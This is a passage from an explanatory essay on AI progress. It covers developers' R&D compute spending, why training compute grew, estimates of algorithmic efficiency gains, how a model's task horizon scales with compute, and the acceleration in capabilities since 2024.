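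Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these figures with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. OpenAI's R&D budget was more than twenty times as large as either company's, so heavy spending on experiments isn't limited to the largest developers.

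Denain and Wu suggest that MiniMax's higher share might mean that companies behind the frontier can copy what works and skip experiments, but Z.ai doesn't fit that pattern. Also, about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from a single video model whose compute is very uncertain.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations probably differ. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's other R&D work used its chips half as efficiently as its final runs, the final runs' 9.6% share of spending would be about 17.5% of the operations.

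R&D took almost three quarters of OpenAI's compute in 2024 but about half in 2025, with inference taking the rest. R&D spending still rose, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, which buys about 2.7 times as much computing power after a 1.49x improvement in price-performance. R&D compute therefore appears to have grown more slowly than OpenAI's total, even though GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

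### Why training compute grew fastest

Pilz and colleagues attribute the gap between the growth of clusters and the faster growth of training compute to lower-precision arithmetic and longer training runs. The speed of company-owned clusters grew 2.7x a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.0x a year in the fastest number format each chip supports, so lower precision added a factor of about 1.11. Training runs also became 1.4x longer each year. The product of 2.7, 1.11 and 1.4 is 4.2, which matches the older estimate of annual growth in training compute. Without lower precision and longer runs, training compute would have doubled about every 8.4 months instead of every 5.8.

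Lower precision means storing each number with fewer bits. This reduces accuracy, but halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed. Between 2019 and 2025, developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic and partly to 8-bit. Epoch AI's database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so part of the measured growth in FLOP consists of simpler operations. Going from 8 bits to 1 would take three more halvings, so lower precision could raise peak speed by at most about another eightfold, and only if models still trained well with such coarse numbers.

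Run length is closer to its limit. Epoch AI estimates a ceiling of 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2, and on the current trend the longest runs would reach it in May 2027. The longest runs in late 2026 would last a little over seven months, leaving room for only about 20% more growth. The limit may be shorter. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected runs to stop getting longer, or even to shorten, because faster algorithmic progress makes being locked into a long run a greater disadvantage.

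Developers can also give a larger share of their compute to a single run. There is less historical evidence for this, because nobody has published how a developer split its compute over a long period. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed needed for the largest runs grew 3.4x a year, while the speed of the leading clusters grew 3.0x. Over six years, that would roughly double the share of a leading cluster that a single run needed, but the difference between the two growth rates is not statistically significant. OpenAI's spending also suggests a small effect. A 2.2x rise in spending and a 1.49x improvement in price-performance explain growth of 3.3x a year, and longer runs bring it to 4.6x. Larger shares and lower precision together need to add only another 1.09x to reach 5x.

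If longer runs and lower precision stopped contributing to growth in training compute, the share of R&D compute that a developer gives its largest run would have to rise much faster. If the developer's R&D compute grew 3x a year and it still wanted its largest run to grow 5x a year, that share would have to grow 1.67x a year. Starting from 9.6%, it would reach half of R&D compute in a little over three years and all of it in about four and a half, leaving nothing for experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that shifting compute towards training could sustain 5x annual growth for only another one to two years.

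The leading developers' share of the world's chips is also limited. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they will use about 80% of that stock within five years. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's total.

### What this does to growth accounting

The choice of compute series largely determines how much progress an analyst attributes to algorithms. With the elasticity that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, the observed growth in time horizon implies that effective compute grew about 14.6x a year. If training compute grew 5x a year, as it did for the largest models, algorithmic efficiency grew 2.9x. If training compute grew 1.55x, roughly the upper limit for most of the best models after GPT-4, algorithmic efficiency grew more than 9x. The slower rate applies only after GPT-4, so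 it is wrong for the whole period since 2019. But using the 5x rate for the years after GPT-4 credits compute with gains that came from models much smaller than the largest.

The decomposition requires the training compute of the models whose capability is being explained, but this leaves out most of what developers spend on R&D. GPT-5 looks like a case of better results from less compute, yet OpenAI needed a larger R&D budget to find and test the methods that made it possible. Training compute is also hard to define when developers use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, because there is no agreed rule on whether the large model's compute counts towards the smaller model's total.

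Whitfill and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using all of OpenAI's R&D compute. They think this is more accurate than estimating experimental compute from training runs, which requires assuming that the two grow together. Their data come from OpenAI's tax filings from its years as a nonprofit and from Epoch AI's spending data. They assume that OpenAI spent nothing on inference in 2018 and 2022. To convert dollars into operations, they also had to guess which chips OpenAI used, at what prices and how efficiently. The series covers only one company. R&D compute is the better measure for studying what happens if growth in a developer's whole budget slows, but it can't by itself show how much of the gains came from larger runs and how much from experiments.

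There isn't enough public information to do either calculation well for 2026. There appear to be no public estimates of training compute for the year's leading closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and in May Epoch AI described its data on closed models released after early 2025 as limited. The largest run Epoch lists is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from there would imply a run of about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by November 2026. Colossus 2 could complete a run of that size in under three months at 40% of its peak speed, so the trend could have continued on existing hardware, but it isn't publicly known whether any developer has trained a model on that scale.

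## Whether algorithmic progress is a separate input

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency, because developers don't retrain old models with new methods to measure how much compute the methods save. Some researchers compare released models, and most of their central estimates of the efficiency gain lie between 3x and 20x a year. Others train small models with the methods and data of different years. Their experiments suggest that much of the gain comes from better data, or from methods that help most in large training runs. If compute growth slowed, the effect on algorithmic progress would depend on how much the data and these methods each contributed.

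### Estimates from released models

The simplest approach is to pick a level of capability and track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. Suppose the first model to reach some score used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and two years later another model reached it with 10<sup>24</sup>. The compute needed fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2x a year.

This approach makes few assumptions about how capability depends on compute, but only a handful of models qualify at each capability level. Ho and colleagues applied it to ten overlapping ranges of their capability score and found rates from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. A single pair of models can distort the result. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treated as a monthly rate, that fivefold gain would compound to more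 than 200 million-fold in a year. More likely, OpenAI already had more efficient methods when xAI trained Grok 4.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model of compute, date and performance. Ho and colleagues use the equation

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where *C* is a model's capability score, *F* is its training compute, *k* is the effect of compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. Raising *b* by Δ*b* has the same effect as multiplying compute by exp(Δ*b*/*k*), so that factor is the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

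Estimating *k* is hard because compute and methods improved together. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1). Each family has four models of different sizes, built with the same methods and data, so differences within a family should reflect compute alone. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which implies algorithmic progress of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year. By this estimate, leading models would have gained about 0.3 units of capability a year with no growth in training compute, compared with the 0.55 units they actually gained.

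The 6x estimate has a range of 1x to 50x, mostly because estimates of *k* differ across the three model families. Using Llama 2 alone gives about 4x a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20x. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs, and they trust it less. When they estimated *k* from all models at once, the result fell to 2.7x. They think this is too low because the method attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

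The estimate of 3x a year that Epoch AI has long used comes from an earlier paper. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training. Parker Whitfill, who later worked on the horizon model, pointed out that the paper treats all developers' methods as equally good at any given date. This assumption makes algorithmic progress look too slow if the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, and too fast if developers with weaker methods use extra compute to keep up. The true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Estimating *k* within families removes part of this problem, but it means applying a value from one company's models to everyone else's.

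Anson Ho, who worked on both papers, reviewed the evidence in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess is 10x a year for all training, including the stages after pre-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The essay also lists an estimate by Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Scher tracked the least compute needed to reach fixed benchmark scores between 2023 and 2025. That compute fell by a median of 16x a year across score levels, and by a weighted average of about 60x.

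| Estimate | Design | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model, pre-training only | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Residual from growth in time horizon | 3.5x | 2x to 37x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model, *k* from Llama families | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues | Least compute at fixed capability | 10x | 2x to 400x |
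| Ho and colleagues | Regression on compute and release date | 20x | 7x to 40x (95%) |
| Scher | Least compute at fixed benchmark score, with judgement | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) |
| Anson Ho | Judgement, all training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

These seven estimates all indicate fast progress, but they share data and weaknesses, so together they are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use after pre-training. Some also tune their models for popular benchmarks, which makes efficiency appear to improve faster than it does in ordinary use. Anson Ho gets a lower estimate, an improvement of 2x to 5x a year, by comparing two OpenAI models directly. The newer one, gpt-oss-20b, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

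Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, the author suspects that this figure includes some gains that outside estimates already count as growth in compute. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, buys more chips, and finds that connecting them lowers utilisation to 40%. If its engineers get utilisation back to 60%, the company might call this a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but an outside estimate that assumes constant utilisation has already counted it. The author is not an expert and is guessing at what Amodei included, but anyone who multiplies a company's figure for algorithms by an outside estimate of compute risks counting such gains twice.

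### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's figure measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the gain in the best models' capability that comes from better methods at a given level of compute. Forecasting the longest time horizons requires the frontier rate, while the catch-up rate indicates how soon smaller developers can match today's leading models.

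Later developers can catch up faster by learning from existing models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with about 3% of the compute used to train the original. Distillation saves compute for anyone who already has the larger model, but it doesn't produce a model more capable than the best one available.

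Smaller companies can multiply their effective compute severalfold by training on the outputs of other companies' models, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its models without permission. The essay *The sample efficiency black hole* cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. It attributes the short gap to data, because competitors can extract data by querying a model but can't copy its training methods that way.

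Distillation doesn't explain all of the measured progress. Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main analysis, and including them lowered the estimate only from 6x to 5x. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so some of the remaining models may also have learned from larger ones.

Algorithmic progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with models that nobody has built. Measuring how much new methods have contributed since GPT-4 would require training a model with GPT-4's methods and today's compute. Researchers can make a similar comparison at small scale by training new models with old methods.

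### Experiments with old methods

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper estimated for 2012 to 2023. They started with a transformer, the design behind current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers). In an ablation experiment, they replaced its components with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

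Most of the gains were small. Moving a normalisation step from after each layer to before it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, and so did a newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. A better way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function saved 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the adjustments made a difference of less than 5%.

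Multiplying such results overstates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate effects gives 3.43. Components that work well together can perform badly when a researcher replaces only one of them. Even with generous estimates for improvements they didn't test, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

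Researchers found most of the missing gain by testing the same change at several scales. Before the transformer appeared in 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM (long short-term memory). In training runs of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same accuracy. At about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, it needed 26 times less, so a thirtyfold increase in compute made its advantage about four times as large.

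On a chart of prediction error against compute with logarithmic axes, each design follows a roughly straight line. The four component changes saved the same fraction of compute in training runs of every size, so they shifted the line without changing its slope. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer makes the line steeper, which widens the gap between the two designs as training runs grow.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other gain that depends on scale. Until 2022, developers followed a rule that made their large models too big for the amount of text they trained on. Under the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published that year, developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the switch reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten over most of the range from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>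 FLOP, with larger savings for larger runs.

The paper's estimates, extended to 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, give a 21,400-fold gain over the LSTM. The switch to the transformer contributes a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla rule nearly 10, together 91% of the total on a log scale. For 2012 to 2023, the total gain is 6,930-fold, or 2.23x a year. A revised version of the paper puts the gaps between the LSTM and the transformer at 7.9x and 29x and lowers the total to 3,360-fold, but the share that depends on scale barely changes.

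The large totals depend on a long extrapolation. The experiments stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale to which the totals apply, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10<sup>17</sup>. If either architecture's scaling trend changes beyond the tested range, the estimated gain could be far too high or too low. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better LSTM training settings might narrow the gap between the two. The experiments show fairly clearly that the gap grows over the range tested, but its size in a leading model is much less certain.

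Gains that depend on scale also make the rate of algorithmic progress depend on the algorithm used as the baseline. Suppose developers stop inventing new methods and simply increase training compute 4.2x a year. They use mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the model for each piece of text and save about a factor of two in compute. Their algorithmic efficiency then grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at about two relative to an ordinary transformer.

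This matters for the time-horizon trend because it begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. The models from which Whitfill and colleagues estimated the elasticity γ were also transformers, so γ already includes the transformer's advantage in large runs, which should not be counted again as algorithmic progress. Without the switch from the LSTM, the 21,400-fold gain shrinks to about 25-fold. At 3.5x a year, algorithmic efficiency would have grown about 1,800-fold between GPT-2 and o3. The remaining improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured explain less than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale, so the rest must come from data, later training stages, or error in the estimate.

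### Better data

Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web pages. Developers now filter and mix their data much more carefully, pay experts to write examples, and use AI models to generate synthetic data for the skills they want. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by 2025. Companies would be unlikely to keep paying so much if data made little difference, though their spending doesn't prove that data is the main cause.

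In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published recipe for building a model and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest compute budget, better data had cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

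If the gains from data and recipes multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9x a year, with data accounting for about two thirds of it on a log scale. The total may be low because Patel and Han used small models and public data, and left out RL and other later training, where companies have invested heavily since 2024. Their 3.7-fold gain from recipes is also well below the 25-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for much larger runs. This gap could arise if gains grow with scale, but the two teams also measured performance differently.

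A comparison with GPT-2 gives a similar total. Nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes about a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a 100-fold gain from everything else, or 1.9x a year. The essay's rough guesses are that data contributed a factor of eight, learning algorithms five, and tuning for particular hardware 2.5.

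Better data can help without a larger training run, but developers may need a lot of compute to make it. In RL, a model may attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times to produce successful answers that the developer can train on. *The sample efficiency black hole* describes this as turning compute into data. Expert-written examples depend more on money and finding the right people. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. According to the article in Transformer, other fields still need data from people or from real use, which could hold back progress even if developers have plenty of compute.

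### If compute growth halves

These findings support different forecasts for a slowdown. If growth in training and experimental compute fell from 4.17x to about 2x a year, the continuous growth rate would halve. Before the slowdown, the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, given the elasticity of 0.454 and algorithmic progress of 3.5x a year from the growth accounting.

If algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it eventually slows to about 1.9x a year and the horizon's doubling time rises to 13.7 months. Researchers at AI companies give this assumption some support. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that work in small models and fail in large ones, so developers can't rely on an idea that works in small models until they have tested it in expensive experiments.

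If the algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs, progress slows as soon as the runs stop growing as fast. The doubling time would again be 13.7 months if all of the 3.5x depended on scale, but about 11 months if half did. Nobody knows what share has depended on scale for leading models since 2019. Ho and colleagues wanted to test for such an effect but had too few models of sufficiently different sizes.

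The two explanations differ on what happens if a developer moves compute from experiments to its largest run. Gains that depend on scale would continue as long as that run kept growing, whereas a shortage of experiments would gradually reduce the supply of new methods. But both imply a bottleneck for self-sustaining software progress. Anson Ho notes that existing models of an AI-driven research boom leave out gains from larger training runs, so they may overstate how much research effort contributes. He now considers such a boom less likely than he did before reviewing this evidence, but still possible.

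If algorithmic progress comes mainly from data that developers can keep improving without more compute, it continues at 3.5x a year and the doubling time rises only to 9.3 months. That forecast is more plausible if a shortage of chips or power slows compute growth than if a shortage of money does, because a company with less money would probably cut its data budget too. If most new data comes from RL and synthetic generation, slower compute growth would also slow the supply of data, and the doubling time would move back towards 13.7 months.

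Anson Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than methods that need ever larger runs, which suggests that data was the main source of recent gains. This improvement is weaker evidence that progress can happen without compute altogether, because developers kept spending more on R&D compute.

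## How much capability each doubling of compute buys

All the slowdown forecasts above use an elasticity γ of 0.454, which means each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by about 1.37. A tenfold increase makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. If the true value is higher, larger training runs explain more of the past trend and better methods explain less. If γ changes as models grow, the doubling time will change even if the inputs keep growing steadily.

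### Models that differ only in size

The cleanest test of γ uses families of models that differ in size but share methods and data. Algorithmic efficiency is then the same for the whole family, and a constant γ implies

$$\log Y = \text{constant} + \gamma \log C$$

This is a straight line with slope γ, and a family with better methods should have a higher line with the same slope.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families in which methods and data quality vary little between sizes. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores, using a method by METR's Thomas Kwa. They measured horizons directly on METR's tasks only for the Llama models. They made those measurements less carefully than METR normally does and advise giving them less weight.

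The experiment produced 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The fit gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own constant, to absorb differences in level, but used one slope for all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after the constants (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). It would explain 100% only if the points for each combination fell on a straight line and all the lines had the same slope.

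The lines levelled off somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text. The largest model has 405 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the smallest, which has 8 billion. Under the Chinchilla rule, Meta would have used the same extra compute to increase both parameters and text about sevenfold. Adding parameters without adding text gives diminishing gains, which could flatten the lines even if γ is constant for models whose parameters and text increase in proportion.

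To adjust for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to predict each model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its size and training data. They then replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. The shared-slope R² rose to 0.949, and the γ of 0.454 comes from this adjusted fit.

The fit is good, but it covers only two model families, and its 30 points are not independent because the same models appear on several benchmarks. Both families date from 2024, when the best models had horizons of less than an hour, so applying the slope to tasks that take days or months is an extrapolation.

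### Higher estimates

The Llama families that Ho and colleagues used to measure algorithmic progress provide another estimate. For each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, their capability score rose by 0.18 for the original Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. They also fitted a formula that converts capability into time horizon:

$$Y = \exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58)$$

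Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability score. Multiplying each family's slope by 3.69 gives γ values of 0.66, 0.74 and 0.44, with a mean of 0.62. At the mean, ten times the compute makes the horizon 4.2 times as long. The Llama 3.1 figure is close to 0.454, but that is weak confirmation because both estimates rely on the same models.

How much of the trend compute explains depends heavily on whether γ is 0.454 or 0.62. Suppose training compute grows 4.17x a year and the horizon doubles every 6.8 months. With a γ of 0.454, larger training runs account for about 53% of the horizon's growth. Tadepalli takes this split from Whitfill and colleagues and attributes 46% to algorithms, with a range from 31% to 71%. With a γ of 0.62, larger runs would account for 73%, and algorithmic efficiency would have grown only 1.7x a year. With a γ of 0.85, larger runs would account for all of the growth.

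Comparing models from different developers and years gives an even steeper relationship. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, an online analysis, combined METR's horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and found a slope of 0.694, meaning that models with ten times the compute had about five times the task length. The title includes "kind of" because newer models also have better methods. For example, Qwen2 72B used roughly as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but could complete much longer tasks.

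In terms of the growth accounting, the slope across models is

$$\text{slope} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{g_A}{g_C}\right)$$

With a γ of 0.454, a slope of 0.694 implies that algorithmic efficiency grew about 2.1x a year while training compute grew 4.17x. That is slower than most direct estimates of algorithmic progress, but the fit is too loose (R² of 0.73) for the difference to be meaningful. The data also lack compute estimates for o1, o3 and other recent models. Release date predicted task length better than training compute did, as expected if methods improve with time. A fit to GPT models alone, based on only four points, gives 3.2 times the task length for each tenfold increase in training compute.

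Confusing the two slopes can change a forecast substantially. The online analysis associates 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP with a horizon of about 2.5 months and extrapolates that a 100-year horizon would take around 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP. This assumes that methods keep improving alongside compute, as they did in the past. If methods did not improve and γ were 0.454, reaching the 100-year horizon would take about 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP, a hundred times as much.

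The capability scores also give a rough conversion to ECI points. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 0.84 higher than the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the ECI puts the two models 20 points apart. By that conversion, tenfold training compute adds about 9 ECI points (7 to 11 across the Llama families), or nearly 3 points per doubling. Using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead raises the central estimate for tenfold compute to about 11 points.

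Training compute growing 5x a year would therefore add about 6 ECI points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. On the central estimate, larger training runs explain less than half of that rise, and even less if the best models' training compute has grown more slowly than 5x a year. The rest must come from better methods and data, or from compute these estimates leave out, such as inference compute.

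### Why the same growth looks different on different measures

A steady gain in compute can produce a straight line on one chart, an exponential curve on another and a plateau on a third. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain this by starting from loss, which falls as a power law in training compute:

$$L = a\,C^{-m}$$

The part of the loss that more training can remove follows a power law in compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by the same percentage, so the absolute improvements keep shrinking. With the exponent from the Chinchilla work, halving this part of the loss takes about 90 times as much compute.

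A model's chance of making a mistake at any one step is roughly proportional to *L*. If a task has *n* steps, each with an independent chance of error ε, the model succeeds with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to a required success rate *q* gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

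Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. The error rate falls as a power law in compute, so the horizon rises as a power law, which means γ is constant.

The table shows a hypothetical model whose effective compute grows tenfold a year. Its error rate per step starts at 1% and falls fast enough to give a γ of 0.454.

| Year | Error per step | Success on 100-step tasks | 50% horizon | Gain in ECI since year 0 |
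|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 37% | 69 steps | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35% | 70% | 197 steps | 9 points |
| 2 | 0.12% | 88% | 560 steps | 18 points |
| 3 | 0.04% | 96% | 1,595 steps | 27 points |

The success rate on 100-step tasks rises by 33 percentage points in the first year and by only 8 in the third. But the horizon grows by the same factor every year, and the ECI rises by the same number of points. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with two software engineers. One checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes within each interval, so extra compute helps less and less as the success rate approaches 100%. The other wants the agent to complete ever longer tasks and keeps benefiting from larger models.

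The derivation supports a power law but gives too low an exponent, γ. If the error rate per step followed the loss, doubling the horizon would take 90 times as much compute, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.15, a third of the measured value. Steps in real tasks are not independent, and a model that notices and corrects its mistakes can finish a long task despite making several, so the horizon may grow much faster than the loss falls.

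The compute needed to raise a benchmark score depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. Epoch AI calculates that going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on a benchmark with a steep slope and about 35 on one with a shallow slope. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, that is about 30 times as much compute in the first case and nearly 8,000 times in the second. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports gains of about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, for models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Below that, most models did little better than guessing. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter. Both figures come from comparing different developers' models, so they include some of the effect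 of better methods.

Tadepalli measures capability as the share of AI research that models can do. Tadepalli uses human completion times for 96 of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. With a γ of 0.454, each doubling of effective compute would automate about a third of the remaining work. Because that fraction stays the same while the remaining work shrinks, each doubling adds less to the total share automated. The estimate assumes that METR's tasks have the same distribution of lengths as real research work, which nobody has established.

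Another approach compares AI with the spread of ability among people. Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, guesses that tenfold effective compute would raise a model's skill by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession and allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast. The estimate applies to AI that already matches top human researchers, and Greenblatt calls the analysis speculative.

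Results from current models suggest a gain nearer one standard deviation. GPT-4 used perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored about one standard deviation higher on exams such as the LSAT and the GRE. On competitive programming and mathematics problems, o1 beat o1-preview by about one standard deviation, and o3 beat o1 by about the same amount. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1.

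The effect of a constant gain in standard deviations on rank depends on the starting point. In a profession of two million people, moving from the median to one standard deviation above it takes someone from about 1,000,000th place to 300,000th. Moving from three to four takes them from about 2,700th to 63rd. The same tenfold increase in compute could therefore look like a much bigger improvement among the best professionals than among average ones.

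### Whether γ stays constant

The levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data did not disappear entirely after the adjustment for balanced training. Whitfill and colleagues therefore refitted the adjusted data with a formula that lets the elasticity change with compute:

$$\gamma(C) = \gamma_0\, C^{\rho}$$

γ is constant if ρ is zero, and falls by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in compute if ρ is negative. The best fit had a negative ρ and an R² of 0.972, compared with 0.949 for the straight line. Adding this one parameter removed almost half of the variation that the straight line left unexplained.

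Still, the bend depends on a few large models from two families. It could also come partly from estimating horizons from benchmark scores, since a model near the top of a benchmark has little room to show further gains. Whitfill and colleagues call the bend weak evidence of diminishing returns and use the curved version only to check their forecasts. In that check, a compute slowdown causes longer delays.

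The historical trend gives some evidence against a steep decline. At 14.6x a year, effective compute would have grown by about seven orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and o3. If γ had fallen by 10% with each order of magnitude, it would have fallen by more than half in total, and the doubling time would have more than doubled. METR's data show no such slowdown. Either γ fell more slowly, or growth in effective compute sped up enough to offset the decline.

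There is also reason to expect γ to rise. The formula for *n* assumes that every extra step adds the same risk of failure. A model that reliably detects and repairs its own errors would avoid much of that risk, so going from a one-month task to a two-month task might take a smaller improvement than going from one hour to two. This is still a conjecture for leading models, because measurements on tasks that long are poor or missing.

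Greenblatt finds hints of higher returns outside language models. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, and the training curve of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, suggests 2 to 4. Both comparisons are loose, because brains differ in more than size and Greenblatt read the AlphaGo Zero figure off a single training run. The right test would compare separate runs of different sizes.

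New methods could also raise γ if they steepen the scaling law, as the switch to the transformer did. The Llama estimates show no sign of this, since γ was lower for Llama 3.1 than for the two older families. But with only four models in each family, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise.

Even a gradual change in γ would eventually disrupt the steady doubling trend. The next table starts with a two-hour horizon and a γ of 0.454 and holds effective compute growth at 14.6x a year for five years.

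| Change in γ per tenfold effective compute | γ after five years | Doubling time after five years | Horizon after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% | 0.25 | 12.6 months | 190 hours |
| No change | 0.45 | 6.8 months | 880 hours |
| Rises 10% | 0.79 | 3.9 months | 6,800 hours |

All three cases have identical inputs. After one year, the horizon reaches 6.3, 6.8 or 7.2 hours, and METR's measurements are too imprecise to distinguish these values. After five years, the longest horizon is 36 times the shortest.

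If γ kept falling in this way indefinitely, the horizon would also have a ceiling. With a 10% decline per tenfold increase in compute, the two-hour horizon could never grow more than about 20,000-fold, to roughly 20 years of full-time work, however much compute developers used. If γ kept rising indefinitely, the doubling time would shrink towards zero. Data spanning four orders of magnitude of compute can't support either extreme, but they also can't rule out a 10% change per tenfold in either direction over the next few years.

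Repeating the Llama and Qwen experiment with newer families, on tasks that take people several hours or days, would narrow that range.

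## The acceleration since 2024 as a test

The ECI and METR's time horizon both began to rise faster in 2024, but growth in training compute, the main measured input to AI progress, did not speed up to match. This gives researchers something close to a natural experiment, but they disagree about whether the faster pace was a temporary effect of scaling up RL or a sign that capability depends less on compute than they had thought.

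### What sped up, and by how much

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. METR's own fit to models released since 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days, compared with about 200 days since 2019. These estimates differ partly because only a few models set a record each year, so the result depends heavily on when the fit starts.

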